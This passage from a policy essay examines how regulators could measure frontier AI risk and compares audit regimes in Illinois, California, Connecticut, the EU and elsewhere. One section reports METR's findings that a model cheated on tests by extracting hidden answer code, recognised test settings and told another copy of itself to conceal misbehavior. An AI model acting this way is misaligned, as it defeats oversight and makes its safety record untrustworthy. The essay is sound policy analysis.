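A developer could also meet a limit on incidents per use by inflating the number of uses. If it splits every conversation in two, its rate halves without making anyone safer. A power company can't inflate its megawatt-hours this way, because a meter records each one and a customer pays for it. The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One agent's task might take a minute and another's a week, so the same number of incidents per million tasks could reflect very different amounts of activity. Incidents per hour of operation would be harder to manipulate, though a fast agent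 does more in an hour than a slow one.

Under either kind of limit, a government would want zero catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, so the regulator has to measure something that comes before them, such as the model's capabilities.

### What a frontier model can do

METR tests whether AI models can complete long software tasks. Its main measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The test set has more than 100 tasks, which take a person from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

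When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
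|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

If a law had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have been within the limit under the usual method and over it under either of the others. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

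The right way to score a model's cheating on a test depends on the purpose of the rule, so a regulator couldn't simply pick the method that looks most honest. A company that wants reliable software should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking might treat the theft of hidden source code as evidence of the skill it wants to measure. But the theft doesn't prove that the model could have done the original task, so counting it as a success could greatly exaggerate the model's ability to do AI research.

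METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, would not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on dangerous capabilities. It relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test results supplied by OpenAI, which also wrote the threshold. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgment, and an agency that wanted to fine a developer for crossing such a threshold would need much stronger evidence.

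Cyber capability is easier to define than most safety targets. A tester can hide text on a computer that the model can reach only by breaking in, then check whether the model finds it. Another tester can repeat the task, and the results come before the model is released. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, includes hacking tasks in its tests of frontier models, which shows that a public agency can do this work itself. The link between test results and harm is less certain, because a practice network may have no security staff watching for intruders, and a real attacker may have better tools and more time than the model had in the test.

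Biological capability is harder to test because testers can't let anyone use a model to try to make a dangerous pathogen. They can ask the model questions that experts find difficult, but a right answer doesn't show that a novice could use it. A better experiment would give harmless laboratory work to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only the internet, and measure the model's help as the difference in their success rates. If 5 percent succeeded without the model and 10 percent with it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The developer would probably have released another model by the time they finished.

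### What a frontier model tends to do

A model's disposition is what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it follows the rules of a task when breaking them would let it finish faster. Capability is easier to measure because a single success can prove it. A model that breaks into a practice network once is capable of doing so, even if all its other attempts failed. One instance of good behavior proves almost nothing about disposition, and even a thousand prove almost nothing if the model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested.

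(Failure is weak evidence even for capability. The testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, or the model may have held back. A capability test is therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.)

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would defeat the test much as Volkswagen's software did, even if nobody had designed it to. Suppose a model recognizes 95 percent of tests and never exceeds its permissions in those, but exceeds them in 1 task in 100 when it believes nobody is checking. Testers would see a violation in only 1 test in 2,000, which is one-twentieth of the rate when the model believes it is unobserved. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this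 error.

Whether an AI agent stays within its authorized scope is partly a matter of its disposition, and how easily reviewers can check compliance depends on how the developer defines the scope. If an agent may use three named servers, reviewers can check the logs for a connection to a fourth. If its instructions are to "fix the problem without doing anything unreasonable", two honest reviewers may disagree about whether it complied. Hadfield and Clark note that designers can't foresee and test all the uses of a general-purpose model, so they can't write a complete list of permissions.

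Developers can monitor agents in actual use, which avoids some of the artificiality of tests. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and shared incidents with METR, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. But the number of incidents a developer finds depends on how well it monitors. If agents break their limits 100 times and the monitoring catches 30 percent, the developer reports 30 violations. If it then halves the true number to 50 and improves its monitoring to catch 90 percent, it reports 45, so its record looks worse even though its agents have become safer. A regulator that fined developers for each reported violation would therefore discourage them from monitoring.

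METR goes further and treats some visible misbehavior as reassuring. Because OpenAI caught and reported cheating and concealment, METR thinks OpenAI would probably also have caught more serious problems. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to hide them. Unlike a drop in sulfur dioxide recorded by a reliable monitor, a drop in recorded misbehavior doesn't necessarily show a real improvement in disposition, because the model may have become better at avoiding detection rather than more honest.

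To tell these apart, a tester would have to know how the developer trained the model. METR mentions that OpenAI avoided training the model on its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, because penalizing bad intentions there could teach the model to stop writing them down. According to METR, an ordinary pre-release test can't confirm that a model isn't learning to evade monitoring. Confirming this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

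METR was less independent than a public inspector would be. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Safeguards and stolen weights

A developer can make a capable model less dangerous by adding safeguards that block harmful requests. Testers can measure the strength of these safeguards by the hours of expert work needed to get past them.

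The time a team spends trying to break a model's safeguards is a rough measure of their strength. Suppose a team fails after 100 hours. If its chance of success was the same in every hour, then by the rule of three it can conclude only that a break takes more than about 33 hours on average. If a break takes exactly that long, 1,000 hobbyists who each spend an hour trying would succeed about 30 times. A different team might also know a trick that works in ten minutes, and a result can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a method. A regulator could require regular tests by new teams, with a minimum number of hours, but it should not treat a pass as a lasting property of the model.

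A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A regulator can hardly use the number of thefts as a target, since a competent thief may leave no trace and nobody can recall a copy. Precautions against theft are much easier to check. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the company limits data leaving the computers that store them to 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights over the network would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice. An inspector can verify the limit and try to get around it.

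The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so a rule on weight security would need to require several such precautions. That rule would be a design standard, which the Clean Air Act also allows where measurement is impracticable. The precautions would need frequent updating, because attackers change their methods faster than most polluters do. Surprise break-in attempts by an outside team would help show when a precaution had stopped working.

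### Training compute as a proxy

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is easy to define and can be measured before any harm occurs, and data centers already record it for billing. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes regulating it as the European carbon market regulates emissions. The government would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits. He points out that emissions covered by the European market have fallen by about 47 percent since it began in 2005, despite early mistakes such as issuing too many permits.

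Compute has most of the properties that made sulfur dioxide easy to regulate, but it lacks a stable link to harm. A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, while the harm from a unit of compute depends on its use, which can be a weather model or a model that designs viruses. Christoph writes that "Compute is not harm" and wants permits to supplement evaluations and incident reports.

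He would deal with part of this problem by adjusting the number of permits to the risk. Independent evaluators would examine a developer's safeguards, and a safer developer would need fewer permits for the same run. Without this adjustment, developers would get no credit for better safeguards, just as a limit on coal purchases would give a power company no credit for cleaning its exhaust. Suppose two developers each use 100 units of compute. If the evaluators give one a multiplier of 0.5 and the other a multiplier of 2, the first needs 50 permits and the second 200. That fourfold difference comes entirely from the evaluators' judgment, so the scheme still depends on measurements of capability and safeguards that are hard to make.

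The link between compute and capability also changes over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer can reach with 100 units what used to take 800. A threshold of 500 units would no longer cover a model with that capability. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would need capability tests to know how far. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it use more compute to answer each question, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

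Christoph worries that developers would split up training to stay below a compute threshold. If the threshold were 500 units, a company could train a model with 300, save it and later train it with another 300. A rule could add up all the compute that went into a model, but then officials would have to decide when a heavily modified model becomes a new one. He also warns that governments could use compute monitoring to spy on private research.

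These objections weaken the case for a cap on compute much more than the case for a reporting threshold. With a reporting threshold, a regulator would use compute to choose which models to examine, and would waste some effort on harmless models and miss some dangerous small ones. A cap treats compute as the measure of safety, so the regulator would know accurately how much compute each developer had used but still not know which models were dangerous.

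## How current AI laws and bills divide the work

Illinois, California, New York and the European Union all use training compute to help decide which general-purpose models need special supervision, and none of them treats compute as a measure of safety. Legislators have mostly let covered developers decide how safe their models must be, but disagree about who should judge whether a developer has met that standard.

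### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual compliance audits by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law otherwise closely follows earlier ones in California and New York, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats as a common template.

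The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The House passed the Senate's version 110–0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments.

The Act is fairly precise about the harm it is meant to prevent. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

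The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose model. For legal purposes, then, a chatbot hasn't helped a user if it only gives much the same pointers as Wikipedia. Someone would still have to decide what is substantially similar, and a model that gathers scattered facts into a workable plan would be a hard case.

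But the Act doesn't limit how large the risk may be. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and the responses. It could decide that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe was acceptable, publish that decision and follow its plan without breaking the framework rules, though publication would at least let other people object.

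The developer must then comply with its own framework. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's framework section, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. So the auditor mainly judges whether the developer followed its own framework, and doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

Audits that check developers against their own promises can expose breaches that outsiders would otherwise struggle to detect, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises ten safety tests before each release and runs nine has a deviation to explain, while one that promises three and runs all three gets a clean report. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

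The Illinois arrangement resembles Gujarat's pollution audits before the reform. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state decides whether to seek a penalty. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but an auditor can follow them and still want the client to hire it again the next year. Gujarat barred audit firms from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, but Illinois has no such limit.

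Illinois doesn't license the auditors either. The developer picks them, though they need "demonstrated competence", including experience working with technical experts on frontier model safety. The Act doesn't require any official to recheck a sample of their work, and its civil penalties apply to developers, not auditors. The auditor supplies evidence, the state attorney general decides whether to sue, and a court decides the case, so this is not delegated certification.

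The auditor could have good evidence, because the developer must show it all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. The developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for access to the report, but the developer may again redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material. These redactions will make it harder for the state to judge whether the auditor worked carefully.

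Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve harm that has already happened. Even a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state could learn about such a case early enough to act.

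A developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty for a single violation is also small compared with what a frontier developer could gain from an early release. If skipping a two-week test required by its framework brought in an extra $10 million, a company would still gain $9 million after paying the maximum penalty for a first violation. Bad publicity or lawsuits could reduce or eliminate that gain, since the Act leaves other legal remedies in place, and the attorney general might find several violations in one episode.

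The Act also lets Illinois allow developers to follow future federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules include independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter.

### California's designated verifiers

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates a system for approving independent verification organizations but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

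SB 813 began as something close to Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection, according to the successive summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball had been a fellow, sponsored it. The June 2026 version, analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), relied more on public standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the presumption nor the commission.

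| | Early version | June 2026 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | The attorney general | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| Who sets the safety standard | Each verifier, in a plan the state accepts | The commission, which would write minimum and advanced standards | Nobody has to, though the agency must consider existing standards |
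| What a verifier assesses | Whether a model meets the verifier's requirements | Whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum and achieves "demonstrable outcomes" | A system's risks, using methods the verifier proposes |
| Effect on a lawsuit over harm | A presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care | No presumption | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Almost none of the liability protection survived. If a certified model helps a criminal defraud someone, the victim might sue the developer for negligence. Under the early version, the victim would have had to rebut a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Under the law as signed, the developer can cite an audit done "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", and the court can consider the audit and still find for the victim. Courts can often consider whether a company followed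 industry standards anyway, so the provision may change little. It also has no effect until the state identifies standards.

Without stronger protection or a legal duty, a developer would hire a verifier mainly because customers, insurers or investors might ask for one. A developer with something to hide can choose not to. The law is therefore a weak check on the companies that most need scrutiny, although it could help build a supply of competent verifiers for a later law requiring audits.

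The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing verifiers and the procedures for removing them. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A verifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

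The state will judge verifiers mostly on their competence and conduct. The agency must consider grounds for suspension such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. A verifier whose clients keep having accidents could presumably lose its designation because the accidents cast doubt on its competence, but the law doesn't set a limit on accidents or require the agency to count them.

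The law also doesn't require the data that such a count would need. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarizes its methods and describes changes to its funding and governance. The report doesn't have to include how many systems the verifier assessed, how many it found unsafe or what happened to them later. California could still ask for the pooled client results that Hadfield and Clark would use to judge certifiers.

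### California's register of auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor therefore judges a process. Under the law, the auditor also reports whether the company has followed its own internal safety protocols, where those are within the audit's scope.

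Registration is much less demanding than accreditation. To register, an auditor provides its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and the standards it applies. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. An auditor must make sure its staff are competent, but the law doesn't require the agency to examine them first.

The independence rules are more detailed. An auditor can't evaluate a system it helped design, and it can't assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no waiting period. As in Illinois, the client may pay the auditor.

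The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. Officials are more likely to hear of a bad audit through a complaint. The agency must let the public report misconduct, and it may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to fix or contest the problem. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the existing professional board investigates instead.

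A complaint system works best when someone outside the audit can see that the audit went wrong. A lenient auditor's client has little reason to complain, and other people may not have the report. An employee could report the auditor, and the law protects employees who do. But AB 1405 doesn't require anything like the back-checks that exposed Gujarat's auditors.

Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. The agency estimated that the 2025 version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), though the enacted version may cost more or less. If 50 auditors had to split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $100,000, enough to discourage a small specialist firm.

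Neither law requires an audit. In July 2026 the Assembly committee noted that several California bills had proposed requiring independent audits of AI systems but that none of those requirements had become law. California has therefore begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to use them, while Illinois has done the reverse.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut plans to try private verification on a small scale first. SB 5 requires the state's Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot program in which third parties verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) official summary. The department may approve up to five verifiers. The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy will evaluate the program and recommend what to do next.

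A second bill, HB 5222, replaced the pilot's provisions with substantially similar ones (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). The bill has also become law, as Public Act 26-100 (FastDemocracy, 2026). BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, gives July 1, 2027 as the starting date under SB 5. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* calls the original program a voluntary safe harbor, meaning that companies that join get some legal benefit.

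The target here is compliance with existing law, which is much narrower than safety. SB 5 covers several areas, including consumer disclosures, hiring tools and AI companions, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). Some of these duties are easy to check. If a law requires a company to tell people they are dealing with AI, a verifier can use the product and look for the notice, and an official can quickly repeat the check.

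The pilot could therefore produce useful evidence about whether verifiers are honest, if someone repeats a sample of their checks. It would be harder to learn whether verification makes companies behave better, because companies that volunteer may already be more careful than the rest. The same problem affects comparisons between accredited and state-inspected hospitals. Even a clear success with disclosure notices would be weak evidence that private verifiers can judge the risk that a frontier model will help someone build a weapon.

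### The White House accord

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early October 2026. On September 10, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled, even though Newsom and major AI companies were asking for national standards.

The federal government has a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit described the accord as legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

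External auditors who check internal controls judge a process, though they could still find serious problems, such as a safety team that management ignores. But a bad report isn't a breach of the accord that a court could punish, and the company can leave the accord. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord when it didn't might face a case under ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors, but those laws would only penalize the false claim.

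The accord reaches a group of companies that no single certifier could easily attract, and it doesn't depend on Congress. If the auditors publish detailed findings, outsiders will learn something they can't learn now. If each company picks its auditor, defines the scope of the audit and keeps the report private, the accord will add little to what the companies could already do themselves.

### Direct supervision of general-purpose models in the EU

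The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one system for general-purpose models and another for certain high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also reduce that risk, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity and evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing.

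The Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework, defines levels of risk, explains which levels it will accept and reports on each model. Under the code, outside evaluators should also test many of the most capable models.

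In Europe, as in Illinois, the developer writes the plan. But European law also requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object that the plan is inadequate even if the developer has followed it fully. An Illinois auditor who finds the same weakness can recommend an improvement, but the Illinois Act's penalty for breaking a framework doesn't apply if the developer has followed it.

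The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Because developers aren't the Commission's clients, its staff don't risk losing business by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A fine of that size could outweigh the profit from releasing a model early, while Illinois's penalty for a first violation generally couldn't.

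The Commission would enforce these rules directly, but they don't set a clear performance limit. If it fined a developer for an inadequate risk assessment or inadequate safeguards, the developer could challenge the fine in court, and the Commission would have to defend its finding. A successful attack on the model would be useful evidence, although no model resists every attack. The Commission has the independence and powers that Gujarat's private auditors lacked, but it has no measurement as good as the pollution readings those auditors were supposed to take.

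### Standards and notified bodies for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI cover uses such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets certain public benefits and identifying people by their faces. They also cover AI in some products that already need safety approval. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act generally doesn't set a minimum.

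Technical standards are supposed to make these requirements specific. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, and a provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard might specify how to test a hiring system for errors affecting different groups. Hadfield and Clark object to this arrangement when the standard also sets how many errors are acceptable.

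Most providers of AI systems for the listed uses assess their own compliance. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the software complies, and puts it on the market. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines. For these companies, the EU system resembles the one in which makers of some electronic devices declare that their products meet limits on radio interference, but interference is much easier to measure than whether software ranks applicants fairly.

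Some providers need a notified body, the EU's name for a certifier that a national authority has designated. A facial recognition provider that has fully applied recognized standards can generally choose between checking its own system and hiring a notified body. If there are no such standards, or the provider hasn't fully applied them, it needs an outside assessment. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does the assessment instead. AI in products covered by other safety laws generally goes through the approval procedure for that product.

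The rule for facial recognition is understandable, since a company with no standard to follow can more easily judge its own system too favorably. But the rule requires an outside certifier when the certifier has the least to judge the system against. A good certifier may notice weaknesses that the company missed, but two good certifiers could reach different verdicts about the same system.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. It can ask for more tests, and can run tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It therefore mainly judges a process, though it can look at some results. The provider pays and can usually choose among designated bodies, so the body still has an incentive to please its client. Europe goes further than Illinois in penalizing certifiers. A notified body that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million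 or 3 percent of turnover, as a provider can.

None of this has been tested in practice, because the main duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay in 2025, one of its reasons was that the technical standards, which this route relies on heavily, weren't ready.

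### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Many companies already advertise a private certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers an organization's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organization has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, train staff, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It can leave out any control the standard lists if it justifies the decision.

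A certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to check that the system exists and that people use it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The organization chooses and pays the certification body and decides which of its activities the certificate covers. A company could have a valid certificate for its customer-service tools and none for the team that trains its most capable model, so a buyer needs to read the certificate's scope.

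The certificate attests that the management system conforms to the standard, not that any model is safe. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 answer in 1,000, decides that this is acceptable, records its reasons and monitors the rate. Another company with the same rate decides to fix the problem. Both could be certified, because the standard requires companies to assess and treat their risks but sets no maximum error rate.

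This makes the certificate similar to a meat plant's hazard plan, except that the government doesn't require it. It can help a customer avoid a supplier with no procedures. It may also gain a role in state law, since Illinois developers must explain how they incorporate international standards, and California must consider existing standards when it chooses verifiers. In the EU, though, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't by itself establish that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act.

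### The regimes compared

China's chatbot standard sets numerical limits on unwanted answers, but none of the regimes below sets a comparable limit on how often a frontier model may cause harm. The table describes these regimes as of early October 2026.

| Regime | Target, and who sets it | Who checks, and who pays | What the checker judges | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models (fines possible since August 2026) | A broad legal duty to reduce systemic risks; developers propose the details | The Commission, at public expense | Mainly a process, but it can test the model | Corrective orders, withdrawal of the model, or fines of up to 3% of turnover |
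| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 and August 2028) | Broad legal requirements; standards bodies supply the details | Usually the provider itself; otherwise a notified body that the provider pays | Mainly a process, with some testing of results | No certificate, an order to fix or withdraw the system, or a fine |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer's own published framework | An auditor that the developer chooses and pays | Conformity with the developer's own plan, and internal controls | A lawsuit by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
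| California SB 813 (verifier criteria due by 2028) | No required safety level; verifiers propose methods | A designated verifier, if a company chooses to pay for one | The system's risks, with no set limit | No penalty for the developer under this law |
| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Other state laws and the company's own protocols | A registered auditor that the company pays | Internal controls and processes | A bad auditor can lose its registration; other laws govern the company |
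| Connecticut's pilot (due to start in July 2027) | State laws on AI and data privacy | Up to five approved verifiers | Compliance with those laws, so it varies by duty | Depends on the law the company has broken |
| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Commitments that the companies accepted | An external auditor, presumably at the company's expense | Apparently a process | No legal penalty under the accord |
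| ISO/IEC 42001 (available now) | A private standard for management; the organization sets its own risk limits | A certification body that the organization pays | A process | The organization can lose its certificate but keep operating |

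## Choosing a route and combining the two

The FCC and the EPA both enforce limits they can measure, yet the FCC leaves phone certification to private bodies while the EPA polices power plants itself. A measurable limit makes either route easier, so the choice between them depends on several other considerations, some of which conflict.

### Considerations besides legibility

| Consideration | What it favors | Reason |
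|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | A check before release, by someone the company doesn't pay | A fine can't undo the harm and may exceed what the company owns |
| An agency with little expertise | Private certifiers, at least until the agency can hire | Officials can't enforce a test they don't understand |
| Fast technical change | Broad duties, with tests that officials or certifiers can update | A detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect |
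| Few companies | Direct enforcement | An agency can examine all of them, while certifiers have too few clients to compare |
| Secret evidence | Direct enforcement, or certifiers with security clearance | Every additional reader is another possible leak |
| Commercial pressure | Direct enforcement, or certifiers that the company doesn't choose | A certifier can lose a client by failing it |
| Political pressure | Published criteria, court review and perhaps certifiers outside government | An official can lose a job by offending a minister or an industry |

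Severity matters partly because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can pay at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million and the early release looks profitable. Raising the fine wouldn't change that. The regulator has to check the model before release, or make the company prove in advance that somebody could pay for the damage.

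Frontier AI could cause severe harm, which is a reason for a public agency to judge its safety, but the agency lacks expertise, which is a reason to use a private certifier. The agency can reduce this conflict by hiring outside experts to run the tests and making the decision itself. If it can't do both, it should usually give more weight to the severity of the harm and keep the decision public, because a government can recruit experts but can't reverse a catastrophe. A regulator who expected recruitment to take five years might reasonably disagree.

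Rules that can keep up with fast technical change are harder to protect from political pressure. A broad duty can outlast several generations of models, but it also gives officials more discretion, which gives companies and politicians more to lobby about. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a framework for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It alleges that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models under unspecified criteria. If that is right, a developer can't tell whether an official has acted on evidence or on instructions.

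Having few companies to regulate makes an agency's workload manageable but also makes each company more important to the government. European authorities with a large car industry to protect, for example, were slow to act on high diesel emissions. Publishing a successful attack on a model's safeguards is dangerous, but keeping the evidence secret prevents outsiders from exposing a bad verdict the way the West Virginia engineers did with Volkswagen. A second team with security clearance could do some of that checking.

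### Who audits what in nine industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors.

Stein and colleagues rated seven factors in each regime as low, medium or high, using rough proxies such as the length of technical standards for uncertainty about the risks and specialists' salaries for the rarity of their skills. They then looked at how far public bodies developed the audit, collected the evidence, judged it and supervised the auditors. Public bodies did more of this where a few firms dominated the market and where an audit was "critical". An audit counted as critical if outsiders could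 suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive or the evidence was sensitive.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure. A government first asks how critical an audit is, because a critical one needs an independent auditor. It then asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Finally, it picks the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

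For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and that need access to a model's internal workings. Government-appointed specialists could help. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a company's management and most of its security, and run standard sets of questions through the model's ordinary interface. This reverses the common division of work, in which an agency enforces the numerical limits and private certifiers make the difficult judgments, because the government would keep the least standardized tests for itself.

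Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes who audits, not whether the audits work. They assume that a regime is likely to be effective if its auditors suit its conditions. Aviation shows the weakness of that assumption. It counts as an industry with heavy public involvement at every step, yet the FAA left many of the decisions on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

The study also can't settle where AI belongs. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 across the seven factors, on a scale from 1 to 3, and radio devices averaged 1.43. The estimate for advanced AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86. The low end is slightly above the score for financial securities, which private firms mostly monitor, and the high end is above the scores for all nine industries. Two people who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe could therefore both follow the procedure correctly and choose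 different auditors.

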